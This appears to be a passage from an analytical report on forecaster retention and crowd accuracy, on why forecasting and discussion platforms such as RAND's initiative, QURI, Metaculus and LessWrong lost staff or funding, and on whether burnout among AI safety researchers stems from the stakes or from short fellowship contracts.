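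Specialists can reduce the shared error, which no number of additional generalists can do. In the worked example, the shared part is 0.02, equivalent to everyone being about 14 points off in the same direction. If a customs lawyer explains in a comment that a proposed tariff can't legally take effect before the question closes, and this halves the shared error to seven points, the shared part falls to 0.005.

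The formula also assumes that everyone's forecast is current. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, and news arrives that should move the forecast from 30% to 60%. Each forecaster has a 5% chance of returning on any given day, and the site's figure catches up after five people have updated. That takes about a day with 100 forecasters and about ten days with ten. Being 30 points off for ten days out of 100 adds 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 to the average squared error, three times as much as shrinking from 20 forecasters to five adds in the worked example.

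Payment doesn't fully solve the problem. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) examined the 100 most active of the Good Judgment Project's paid forecasters in its second year and divided the time before each event into monthly windows. It found that 42% of possible forecasts were missing 30 to 60 days before a question was due to resolve, and 51% were missing 90 to 120 days before.

### How soon a platform can tell who is good

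A platform that can identify its skilled forecasters early can give them more weight and try harder to keep them. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied how long this takes, using two seasons of a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. The first season had 188 questions and used unpaid volunteers. Of the 1,939 who signed up and took a set of tests, 559 made at least one forecast, and the researchers analysed the 326 who made at least five. The second season had 398 questions and 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

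Before any questions had resolved, the tests and basic facts such as education explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between the volunteers. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted accuracy better. After 80, a model that used both the tests and past performance, and accounted for how hard each question was and how early each person had answered, explained 57% of the differences. In the second season, the same kind of model explained 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200.

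The figure of 20 questions, which Scientific American also gives in an account of how prediction polls can pick out skilled people, refers to questions that had resolved across the competition. By then, the average volunteer had made 36 forecasts, counting updates. "Past performance" also included how active people were. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted accuracy better than the accuracy of those forecasts did. A platform can therefore identify who keeps returning to update their forecasts before it can identify who is accurate.

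Even so, Himmelstein and colleagues improved the crowd's forecasts on later questions by giving more weight to people their models rated highly. Using past performance alone, the best version reduced the volunteers' crowd Brier score by 12%, from 0.271 to 0.238, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). For the paid workers, the reduction was about 5%. Sophisticated measures of skill improved accuracy only a little beyond what simple ones achieved.

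Most people on a public site never make that many forecasts. Someone who leaves after three forecasts might have been one of the platform's best forecasters, but nobody could tell. This is the strongest reason for a forecasting platform to care about retention.

### Forecasts about AI in 2040

The 188 questions in the competition's first season resolved in about eight months. A platform with four long-range AI questions resolving each year would need five years to reach 20 resolved questions. By then, many of its forecasters would have left and the technology would be very different. For a question about 2040, nobody will have a record on comparable questions when the forecast is most useful.

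A platform could use short-term accuracy as a substitute, or behaviour it can observe immediately. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), the typical size of a forecaster's updates correlated at 0.50 to 0.62 with their accuracy over a season. Other research on forecasting tournaments has found that skilled forecasters make frequent, small updates. But that pattern comes from questions with a steady supply of relevant news, and it may not identify people who are good at forecasting AI fourteen years ahead.

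The assumption that errors average zero can also fail for long-range forecasts. On PredictionBook, people overestimated how often things would happen, especially for distant events. A simple correction fitted to experienced users' forecasts suggests that events they put at 80% happened about 74% of the time if they were less than a year away, but only about 58% of the time if they were more than five years away. If everyone is 22 points too high, that adds 0.22² = 0.048 to the squared error, which is more than v in the worked example. As *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) notes, bias from shared information doesn't diminish as the crowd grows. In forecasts about AI, the shared error could just as easily run the other way, with people expecting too little to happen.

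For these questions, adding forecasters beyond the first few dozen makes almost no difference. Having people who disagree for good reasons matters much more, but a platform can't tell from its scores whether it has them.

### How many members a platform could lose

The table shows how many of a question's forecasters could leave at random before the expected squared error rose by more than 5%.

| Forecasters on the question | Can lose if r = 0.5 | Can lose if r = 0.2 |
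|---|---|---|
| 500 | 480 | 431 |
| 100 | 83 | 56 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A 5% rise in an error of 0.02 would be hard to notice. It would add only 0.001, while even a perfect forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, because the event may or may not happen.

A platform could therefore lose more than half of its forecasters on popular short-term questions, and perhaps four fifths, with little effect on accuracy. On questions with about ten forecasters, it could lose between one and three. These are often specialised questions that a health department or a safety researcher has asked for, and good forecasts on popular election questions don't make up for poor ones here. Bots could fill some of the gaps, but if their errors correlate at 0.77, even a hundred bots are equivalent to only about 1.3 independent forecasters.

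All of this assumes that people leave at random, and the limits are much tighter for core forecasters. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, 54 people, about 5% of entrants, answered more than three quarters of the questions. If everyone else had stayed away, each question would still have had about 40 forecasters, and the formula puts the extra error at 2% to 8% even if a typical question had originally drawn 300. Losing those 54 instead could have left the less popular questions with hardly anyone to update the forecasts.

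## Do platforms fail for lack of volunteers or lack of money?

A platform could close for lack of money while thousands of people still want to use it. It can lose most of its forecasters and still produce usable forecasts, but it needs servers and someone to resolve the questions. Volunteers also tend to leave one at a time, while a funder can withdraw a year's budget in a single decision.

The timing of a drop in participation is a useful clue to which shortage came first. If a platform runs out of volunteers first, participation should fall before the money runs out, whereas if it runs out of money first, people should keep taking part until the staff leave or the site shuts.

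### From Foretell to a read-only archive

The RAND Forecasting Initiative began as Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 2022, a University of Maryland laboratory and the software company Cultivate Labs founded its successor, INFER, with seed money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. INFER hoped to expand to classified government sites. In February 2024, RAND (2024) announced that INFER had become the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

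INFER's forecasters made 30% more forecasts in 2023 than in the season before, according to INFER's *Looking back* (2023), and the average forecaster made 36% more. These figures imply that the number of forecasters fell by about 4% (1.30 ÷ 1.36 = 0.956), a decline that the growth in total forecasts would have hidden. Only about 17% of the 2023 forecasters were new.

The platform was also busy in 2024. The archive that RAND left in place of the site lists 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people over seven seasons. If 2024 was one of those seasons, its 32,565 forecasts were about 16% above the average of the other six. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative drew people from 66 countries that year, down from 85 in 2023, and its number of Pro Forecasters fell from 85 to 50. INFER had paid its Pros, so the drop in their number could reflect a tighter budget, but it could also reflect stricter selection.

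In May 2025, RAND still wanted the programme to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* interviews two people who did well in a tournament that ran from May to September, probably of the same year. RAND later ended the programme. The archive gives no date or reason, and no explanation appears to be public. There also seem to be no participation figures for 2025 to show whether forecasters were already leaving.

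The archive keeps the leaderboards and the history of the crowd forecast on 298 scored questions. Forecasters also wrote 183,752 rationales explaining their forecasts, but the archive doesn't list these as preserved. If they are gone, they may be the larger loss, because a good explanation of China's chip-making problems could stay useful to an analyst for years, while a probability is of little use once the event has happened.

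### Forecasts that nobody used

The founder of Cultivate Labs, which built and ran the platform under all three names, has a different explanation for why forecasting programmes end. The founder said clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because senior managers ignored the results. The two problems were connected, since employees had little reason to forecast for managers who would ignore their forecasts. In about 20 years of selling forecasting software to more than 150 organisations, the founder said, no client had cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate or the software was poor.

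As a software seller, the founder had an obvious reason to say that the software was never at fault, but also a reason not to admit that customers often ignored it. The founder was describing clients in general and didn't say that this was why RAND closed its programme. Selling to the US government had been especially hard because it took introductions from former senior officials and then months of contracting. If seed money runs out before a government customer signs, a platform can close while its forecasters are still active.

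Donors heard a similar complaint in 2026 from someone who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year. The post, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, estimated that the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The author argued that nobody could point to clearly better decisions as a result, whereas other charities could count hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria.

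The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that forecasting research had informed some very important decisions, but that many of the details were confidential. The head also thought think tanks were a fairer comparison, since their benefits are just as hard to trace, and admitted being quite unsure whether the research would achieve enough. Confidential successes may well exist, but they can do little to persuade outside donors.

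This critic thought that people had already put thousands of person-years into forecasting and wasted most of them. Recruiting more volunteers would not have answered that criticism, and a donor who agreed with it would be as ready to stop funding a platform with many volunteers as one with few.

### A fund that closed and a founder who left

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) confirms that its Forecasting Fund stopped operating on 30 March 2026, but it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including one for AI. By one commenter's count, the Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. Even the critic who wanted such grants to end expected them to total at least $5 million in 2026 or 2027.

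The fund's page gives no reason for the closure. A forecasting project that applies to the AI fund will presumably compete with other AI work, which should be easier for a project on AI timelines than for one on elections or influenza.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that made tools for forecasting and estimation, also scaled back in 2026. Its founder was leaving for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, which seemed more valuable than continuing. The founder also mentioned a shortage of money for computing and concern that powerful AI might arrive soon. Coefficient Giving had been one of QURI's funders, but the closure of its fund does not appear to have been the main reason.

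QURI was by then mainly one person, whose departure left it with no full-time employees. It will keep its main tools running, including the estimation programs Guesstimate and Squiggle, but won't develop new software or do new research. It has enough money to maintain the tools for at least four years.

Lack of money did not force QURI to stop, though more of it might have made the founder's choice harder. Raising money had not been easy, and two funders interested in this sort of work, Coefficient Giving's fund and one backed by FTX, had each closed fairly quickly. QURI depended on one person, which programmers call a truck factor of one, and a few hundred more users would not have replaced the founder.

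### Turnout and income at Metaculus

Metaculus has had no trouble attracting people to its contests. Metaculus (2025) reported that more than 3,000 people had entered that year's contest with the blog Astral Codex Ten, twice as many as the year before. More than 17,000 had registered for a contest with the investment firm Bridgewater, over ten times the previous number. The site also broke its daily records for new forecasters and total predictions, though Metaculus didn't give the figures.

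The Bridgewater contest had $25,000 in prizes, or less than $1.50 for each person who registered. Many people were probably more interested in a job, since the previous contest had led to several offers.

Few of the people who registered for the Bridgewater contest can have become regulars in the Metaculus Cup. Even if all 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup had come from the Bridgewater contest, they would have been only about 3% of its registrants. Others may have forecast elsewhere on the site, but a large turnout for one contest is still weak evidence that a question about hospital capacity will have enough forecasters in October.

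A contest's rules can also make returning unnecessary. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* ranked participants by the forecasts they had in place on 17 January. Participants could update their forecasts after that date, but the updates did not affect who won the $10,000 in prizes. Readers who suggested the best questions shared another $3,000.

It is much harder to tell how secure Metaculus's income is. Open Philanthropy had given it $5.6 million by August 2022, and the critic of forecasting grants wrote in 2026 that it was still receiving millions of dollars a year. Metaculus also works with other organisations, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which included its crowd forecasts in an outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season. Eight Pro Forecasters worked on that project. No public accounts appear to show how much these partners pay or how long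 Metaculus could last without grants.

Metaculus was still spending on tournaments in 2026. Its spring bot tournament offered $50,000 to outside bot makers, who entered 111 of the 173 bots, according to Metaculus. While setting its summer budget, Metaculus (2026) expected to ask bot makers to use fewer of the free OpenAI credits it gave them, because these ran out faster than credits from other providers. This is ordinary thrift and is little evidence of the organisation's health. It is also too soon to judge the effect of the Forecasting Fund's closure, since foundations often commit money a year or more in advance.

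Volunteers do some work at Metaculus that other platforms pay for. After Metaculus published its source code, about a third of the code's contributors came from outside the company. Volunteers also run small communities on the site (40 in early 2025), each with its own questions. About a dozen organisations have made their own copies of the code. If Metaculus closed, one of them could start a similar site, though it would have to persuade the forecasters to move.

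Good Judgment Open, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project, was also still running in 2026. The company behind it sells forecasts and training and recruits some of its professional forecasters from the free site, so it has a commercial reason to keep the site open. But without a recent count of active forecasters, we can't tell whether the site is thriving.

### LessWrong's appeal in its busiest year

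In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure said it needed about $2 million for the following year and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. LessWrong's traffic had just reached a record high, so a lack of readers can't explain the shortage of money.

Lightcone had lost its largest institutional funder. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records two grants worth $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong. Good Ventures, which supplied the money, later stopped funding Lightcone's broader field. According to the grantmaker Eli Rose, Open Philanthropy therefore never decided whether to keep supporting Lightcone. Rose still thought Lightcone was a reasonable choice for private donors.

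The Survival and Flourishing Fund was the main institution still giving to Lightcone, and its giving was constrained for reasons unrelated to how many people used LessWrong. About half of its grant recommenders had to stand aside from decisions on Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. The fund's main donor had also helped Lightcone pay a settlement to the bankrupt estate of FTX, and was recovering part of that money by halving later donations.

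More readers would have done little to cover LessWrong's costs. The site cost more than $1 million a year to run, and Lightcone estimated that advertising would earn about $40,000 a year, based on 20 million page views. Doubling its traffic would bring in about $40,000 more.

LessWrong's future also depended on Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue in Berkeley. Lightcone used $3.1 million in donations in 2025. About $1.4 million of that went to Lighthaven, including $1 million of mortgage interest deferred from the previous year. Mikhail Samin, who recommended against donating, argued that LessWrong could run on much less than Lightcone spends. Oliver Habryka promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content if Lightcone closed, but he didn't expect to be willing to run the site for long on a much smaller budget.

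Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), a page on a donation site, shows $1,457,155 raised, about $57,000 above the shutdown line. Lightcone also took donations in other ways, so the total was probably higher. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to add 12.5%, or about $182,000 on the amount shown.

In July 2026 Lightcone started Lightcone Commons, another possible source of income, which helps donors choose grants and charges them a 3% fee. The fee would come to $600,000 on the roughly $20 million expected in the first round. Four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million, before running costs and discounts for large donors. But Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were to provide about $15 million of the first round, and Tallinn's share depended on others giving as much. Another $2 million was to come from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing. The fund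 planned to give away up to three quarters of its remaining money, mainly through that round, so that money won't be available for later rounds.

### Why a few funders may be little safer than one

Lightcone's threshold for shutting down was 30% below its funding target. Having several funders protects such a site less than one might expect. Suppose the site closes if it loses more than 30% of its budget, and each funder independently has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year without being replaced.

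| Equal funders | The site closes if it loses | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 2 or more | 18% |
| 20 | 7 or more | 9% |
| 100 | 31 or more | Under 1% |

With four funders, the site can survive losing one but not two, and the chance of losing at least two is almost as high as the chance that any given funder leaves. Closure becomes unlikely only with many small donors. The estimates for four funders and for many small donors are too optimistic, because real donors influence each other and may lose their money at the same time, as FTX's collapse showed. Lowering the site's fixed costs would also help. If the four-funder site could survive on half its budget, it would close only if at least three funders left, which has about a 3% chance of happening.

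### Fewer staff at the EA Forum

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum, cut about three full-time staff positions there in 2025, the same year the site's use stopped falling. This timing doesn't show that the lost positions were unnecessary or that the remaining staff stopped the decline.

The timing makes either claim hard to support. CEA's *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025) says use fell throughout 2024 and had been fairly stable since January, but one reader pointed out that daily hours spent on the site had been steady since mid-October. The levelling-off therefore began before much of the staff cuts, and may just have been the end of the long fall from the burst of activity over FTX.

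Lack of money alone doesn't explain why CEA cut the Forum's staff. In June 2025 its online team had six full-time posts and a budget of about $1.3 million, but only 2.5 posts went to the Forum, at a cost of about $600,000 a year. The others went to projects that fitted CEA's strategy better. Sarah (2026), the Forum's former lead, wanted to concentrate on its strongest authors, but CEA wanted growth. Falling use may have made the Forum look like a poor investment, though she doesn't say so.

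CEA had nobody officially assigned to process new Forum users at weekends, so some waited several days for approval. It asked for volunteers and said that half an hour over a weekend would clear the queue. The delay would barely affect the Forum's usage figures, because people who give up before being approved are never counted as active users.

Another reader calculated that the Forum cost about $6 for each hour people spent on it, and argued that it was overfunded because most users wouldn't pay that much. Someone else replied that reading the Forum had added at least $400 an hour to the value of their charitable work. This assumed that the work was worth at least $1 million over four years and that a fifth of that value came from the Forum. The second person is right that a reader's willingness to pay leaves out benefits to other people, but the $400 figure rests mostly on assumptions.

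LessWrong's cost per hour of use was similar, at over $5, based on a budget of more than $1 million and Lightcone's earlier estimate of 12 million minutes (200,000 hours) of use a year. The two sites may measure time differently, but cost per hour doesn't seem to explain why one forum lost staff to other projects while private donors rescued the other.

### Which cases separate the two causes

| Platform | Participation beforehand | Who paid | What changed first | What was lost |
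|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Strong in 2024, unknown in 2025 | Open Philanthropy gave seed money; later funding unclear | Unknown | All new forecasting, perhaps the rationales |
| QURI | A small community of users | Foundations and private donors | The founder took another job | New software and research |
| Metaculus | Record contest turnout in early 2025 | Grants and partners | No failure so far | Nothing known |
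| LessWrong | Record traffic in 2025 | Private donors and a few institutions | Its largest institutional funder left | Nothing lasting so far |
| EA Forum | Falling through 2024 | CEA | Use fell | About three staff posts |

LessWrong is the best case for separating the two causes, because its use was growing when funders left for unrelated reasons. But the site survived, so it shows only that a popular forum can come close to losing its operator. The EA Forum's use fell before CEA moved its staff, which fits the idea that funders leave when use falls. But CEA had other reasons for the move, and the Forum also stayed open. RAND's programme is the only platform in the table that closed outright, but the most important dates are missing.

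Even a complete set of dates could mislead, because participation depends partly on money. Paying fewer Pros or offering smaller prizes may drive forecasters away, and if the platform closes a year later, its records will show participation falling first. A donor may also withdraw while the site is still busy, expecting AI to do the forecasting soon.

The usual measures of activity can also hide the loss of core contributors. LessWrong's traffic figures count readers, who may keep coming for months after a favourite author stops posting. INFER's total forecasts rose 30% in a year when it apparently had fewer forecasters.

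These cases also leave out the platforms most likely to have failed for lack of volunteers. A site that never attracts more than a dozen regulars rarely has a large grant to lose, and it probably closes without an announcement. The better-known failures therefore make money look more important than it is across all platforms.

RAND's archive could help explain why its programme closed. It has a leaderboard for every season, with forecasters' chosen usernames. Anyone could take the top 50 from each season and count how many appeared on the next season's leaderboard. If about as many returned in the last season as in earlier ones, the programme probably didn't close because its best forecasters had left. If far fewer returned, they may have been leaving before RAND decided to close it.

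## Is strain in AI safety work caused by the stakes or by insecure jobs?

Many people who post research on alignment forums live on fellowships and short grants, so a shortage of money can wear out contributors as well as close platforms. But AI safety researchers also spend their days thinking about how AI could kill everyone, which might be exhausting even in a permanent job. The cause matters because longer contracts would ease worries about funding but do little for fear of human extinction, which therapy might help more.

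### What the 2026 survey measured

The most quoted figures come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg described in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. Of the respondents, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 60% had imposter syndrome (a fear of not being good enough for the job), 59% had some experience of burnout, 56% felt guilt and 54% felt anxiety or worry. About half (52%) said such problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

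The survey covered people working on AI safety, factory farming, other global risks and the effective altruism movement itself, and the published results don't separate these groups. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted the episode, puts the total at about 80. With 80 answers, chance alone gives each percentage a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

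Recruitment is a bigger problem. Clearer Thinking, the organisation Greenberg founded, invited readers of the EA Forum to take a survey about the "psychological challenges" of high-impact work and what helps with them. People who have burned out have more reason to respond than people who are fine. Suppose 1,000 people see the invitation and 300 of them have burned out. If 36 of those 300 respond (12%) and 25 of the other 700 do (under 4%), then 59% of the respondents have burned out, about double the true rate of 30%. The survey could also understate burnout. It was open to people who had already left such work, but those who left in the worst state have probably stopped reading the EA Forum.

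The survey's wording may also have raised the figures. Respondents ticked problems on a list, and the typical person ticked six. Far fewer mentioned the same problems when asked to describe their difficulties in their own words. For example, 22% ticked fear of death, but only about 9% brought it up themselves. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as burnout, which Greenberg said could mean anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function. A question about how hard the work had been on people's mental health had no option for those whose mental health had improved, as a couple of respondents complained.

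The survey is good evidence that many people in this kind of work are struggling, but we can't use it to estimate what share of AI safety researchers are.

### Guilt, dread and little feedback

The stakes could plausibly cause strain. If an hour of work might slightly reduce the chance of human extinction, an hour off always seems like a loss. One respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Therapists who treat people in these fields told Rodriguez that their clients often live in a constant low-level state of emergency. They check the news compulsively, work as hard as they can, and then crash.

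The work also gives little feedback. Forecasters eventually get scores and programmers can see whether their programs run, but a researcher trying to prevent a catastrophe may never learn whether the research helped, because the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show whether anyone prevented one. Rodriguez described believing that the stakes are extremely high while worrying that everyone might be wrong about AI and wasting their careers. Feeling ineffective is part of burnout, and that feeling must be hard to avoid when nobody can tell which work helps.

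Social life can make the strain worse. Greenberg, who lives in New York, was shocked when visiting the San Francisco Bay Area that people could hardly talk about anything except AI, even at parties. People who live elsewhere may have the opposite problem, because friends and relatives find their fears strange. In the survey, 32% reported loneliness or isolation.

But the problems most closely tied to catastrophe, fear of death (22%) and hopelessness or depression (29%), were much less common than imposter syndrome (60%), which has no obvious connection to extinction. Guilt fits the stakes explanation better, though people in many demanding jobs feel guilty about resting.

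Some respondents also said their anxiety fell when they started working on the problem. They believed in the danger before they took the job, which suggests that this belief alone doesn't explain the strain. Working on a frightening problem may be easier than just thinking about it, so the stakes may energize people as well as wear them down.

### Twelve weeks at a time

MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, is one of the main routes into paid AI safety research. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 1,184 two years earlier. MATS made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, had earlier put the acceptance rate at about 15% and said that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better.

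Many rejected applicants try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors put 15% of these returning applicants on their ranked lists, compared with 6% of first-time applicants, and MATS makes its offers from those lists. Reapplying seems to help, or perhaps only the stronger candidates reapply. Even so, 481 of the 567 returning applicants were on no mentor's list and so were rejected for at least the second time.

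Those who get in are well paid, but not for long. The MATS fellowship for winter 2027 lasts 12 weeks and pays $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals. MATS advertised in 2026 that over 80% of fellows receive an extension of six to 12 months, while MATS's *Winter 2026* says that roughly 80% of those who applied for one were accepted. The two figures can describe the same cohort only if nearly everyone applied. Either way, a typical fellow now has nine to 15 months of income before needing another source.

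Fellows had less security in 2024. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 people who applied for that spring's four-month extension, and those accepted had to find their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of them. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes and three (17%) were unemployed. With so few people, the true unemployment rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. If none of the 18 who didn't reply was unemployed, the rate among all 36 was 8%. Many had hoped for safety jobs at leading AI companies, but MATS couldn't identify any of them who had clearly got one.

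Sixteen people also answered a survey at the end of that extension. At least 60% worried about how few jobs there were and how many people wanted them, and between 30% and 50% worried about funding and stability. Fewer mentioned work-life balance or whether making AI safe is possible at all. The survey was about career plans, which naturally led people to write about careers, so these answers are weaker evidence than they seem that insecure jobs cause the strain. Greenberg's survey has the opposite problem, because it was about psychological challenges and its published results include nothing about contracts.

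Some former fellows have directly linked strain to insecure work. In a 2024 MATS survey answered by 72 alumni (46%), 49% were working or interning in AI alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

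### Why a well-funded field has few junior jobs

People struggle to find work in AI safety even though the field has wealthy donors. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. An organisation with money but no spare supervisors hires only people who can already work alone. The big AI companies often move their own engineers into the jobs that put safety research into practice. Interviewees also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, as AI takes over more of the routine work.

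Rough estimates of the field's size suggest that competition for AI safety jobs could be strong. One put the staff of self-identified AI safety organisations at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, and another projected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places for 2026. If those organisations grew by 30% in a year and also replaced 10% of their staff, they would have about 440 openings, or about one for every five fellowship places. A fellow's real odds of finding a job are better than that, because the staff estimate is probably too low, some people hold more than one fellowship, and others go on to universities, governments or AI companies.

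Few people seem to move from one fellowship to another, though. Among 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, only 11% had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 20% at one programme and 7% at MATS. Some of the 647 were still in their first fellowship, so the final figures will be higher.

### The comparison with early-career academics

Early-career academics report similar problems, although few of them expect their subject to cause a global catastrophe. This is the best argument that ordinary working conditions could cause all the strain in AI safety. The table compares the 2026 survey with studies of academics, including two large surveys by the journal *Nature*.

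| Problem | 2026 survey | Academics | What the academic figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 78% | PhD students with work-life balance among their top five concerns (*Nature*, 6,320 people) |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% | Australian PhD students with frequent imposter thoughts (302 people) |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% | PhD students with clinically significant symptoms (15,626 people in nine studies) |
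| Loneliness | 32% | 24% | Doctoral researchers around Berlin who were severely lonely, during the pandemic (222 people) |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% | 51% | Postdocs who had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns (*Nature*, 7,600 people) |

The figures look similar partly because the surveys asked different questions. Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than meeting a clinical threshold, which probably explains most of the gap between 54% and 17%. The 45% includes people who only thought about reducing their hours, so fewer than 45% may have thought about leaving. Academics may well be worse off on the measure closest to a diagnosis, since Greenberg found very few people with clinical disorders, but he gave no percentage.

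AI safety pays better than academia, but its entry-level contracts are shorter. A postdoc's contract usually lasts a year or more, while a new safety researcher's may last 12 weeks. Nobody knows whether the better pay makes up for the shorter contracts, and this weakens an otherwise reasonable argument from people who think the stakes matter most. They argue that academia is known for low pay and too many PhDs competing for too few posts, so if AI safety workers are better paid and just as strained, something else must be adding to their strain, most obviously fear of catastrophe.

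Even perfectly matched surveys with identical results would not reveal the cause, because different causes can produce the same total. Suppose half the people in AI safety have secure posts and half don't, and 50% of them are burned out. Here are two invented ways to get that result:

| Main cause of burnout | Secure posts | Insecure posts | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure jobs | 35% | 65% | 50% |
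| The stakes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by asking AI safety workers what kind of contract they have and comparing strain between the groups. About 45 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap of 30 percentage points, so a survey the size of Greenberg's would have been nearly large enough. Detecting a gap of 15 points would take about 180 people in each group.

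This comparison also has a selection effect. Organisations prefer to hire people who work well without supervision, and those people may cope better anyway. A better study would follow the same people from a short grant into a permanent job and measure whether their strain falls. MATS could also compare the last applicants it made offers to with the first on its waiting list, since the two groups should be much alike. However, that would measure the effect of getting a fellowship, including its mentoring and company, not just the effect of security.

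To test the effect of the stakes, a researcher could compare safety staff with other engineers at the same AI company. The two groups have similar pay and contracts but different reasons to worry about taking a day off. If the safety staff were no more strained, it would be hard to attribute their strain to the stakes. If they were more strained, it might still be because more anxious people choose safety work.

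The two causes may also reinforce each other. In the 2024 alumni survey, 30% said they would have done the MATS fellowship without a stipend. People who believe the next few years will decide humanity's future will accept terms they would refuse elsewhere, which lets a field run on short contracts. Both the urgency of the problem and the next application deadline then give them reason not to rest.

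### Volunteers, independent researchers and employees

People who discuss burnout in AI safety tend to treat everyone in the field as one group, and Greenberg did not publish separate results for people with and without salaries.

Unpaid volunteers, such as people who comment on LessWrong in the evenings, can quit without losing any income, so insecure jobs can't explain their strain unless they are volunteering in the hope of being hired. Some probably are, since employers told MATS that they rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague who has. There seem to be no figures on burnout among alignment forum volunteers.

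Independent researchers who live on grants have the most reasons for strain. They share the field's fears about AI, but their funding also has an end date, and they have no manager and often no colleagues. They also matter to the forums. In the 2024 survey, LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication among MATS alumni, 45% of whom had written one. When a grant runs out, a forum may therefore lose an author for reasons unrelated to its moderators or standards.

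Employees have steadier pay and someone to ask for help, but a bad manager can undo much of that. They are also the easiest group to support, because an employer can cut their workload, offer counselling or insist on holidays, none of which is available to a person working alone on a six-month grant.

### How many people actually leave

Many more people consider leaving than leave, at least among those who got into a good fellowship. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It had earlier reported about 80%, when it had trained 446 fellows. The drop may only reflect a different way of counting.

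If the 25% of MATS alumni who are elsewhere had all left safety work at a steady rate over an average of two years, the exit rate would be about 1.2% a month, well below the 4% in the earlier example of a core of 100. Some of them never took a safety job, so the true rate would be even lower. But MATS is very selective, and its alumni probably find jobs more easily than most. The thousands of applicants it turns away could be giving up much faster, and nobody appears to be counting them.

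These figures also don't show why people left, or whether those who stayed have secure jobs, since someone on a third short grant counts as retained. A 2025 alumni survey is little help, because MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and the survey's table and written summary give different figures for how many worked at safety organisations.

Individual cases are rarely simple either. One person on a residency in the Bay Area in summer 2026 burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. Another resident said workload alone didn't seem to explain it. The person already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and was now surrounded by people who talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties. That supports the view that the subject itself is hard to escape, but someone with the same housemates and a permanent job might have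 coped.

### Support programmes

There is little good evidence on what helps. In Greenberg's survey, people who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to name them as the most helpful thing they had done. But people who tried therapy and found it useless may have been less likely to fill in a survey about what works. Respondents also advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field and to act on early signs of strain such as bad sleep, which is sensible whatever causes it.

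Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit that runs peer groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, says its programme could add four to eight productive hours a week. It bases this estimate on earlier groups from the wider effective altruism community. In 2026 the programme was free, and the organisation planned to prioritise AI safety workers in its next round.

A gain of that size could appear even if the groups had no effect. Suppose someone works 40 productive hours in a good week and 30 in a bad one, and signs up in a bad week. If the follow-up comes in an average week of 35 hours, the programme seems to have added five. Rethink Wellbeing could check this by having a random half of its next applicants start two months later and comparing the two halves before the second half starts. If people's weekly hours typically vary by about ten, it would need around 100 people in each half to detect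 a gain of four hours.

MATS gives its fellows research managers, who help with planning and listen when things go badly. Most fellows on the 2024 extension found their managers very helpful, and nobody dropped out. But all of them had a manager, so there was no comparison group, and people who win a competitive place seldom quit a four-month programme anyway.

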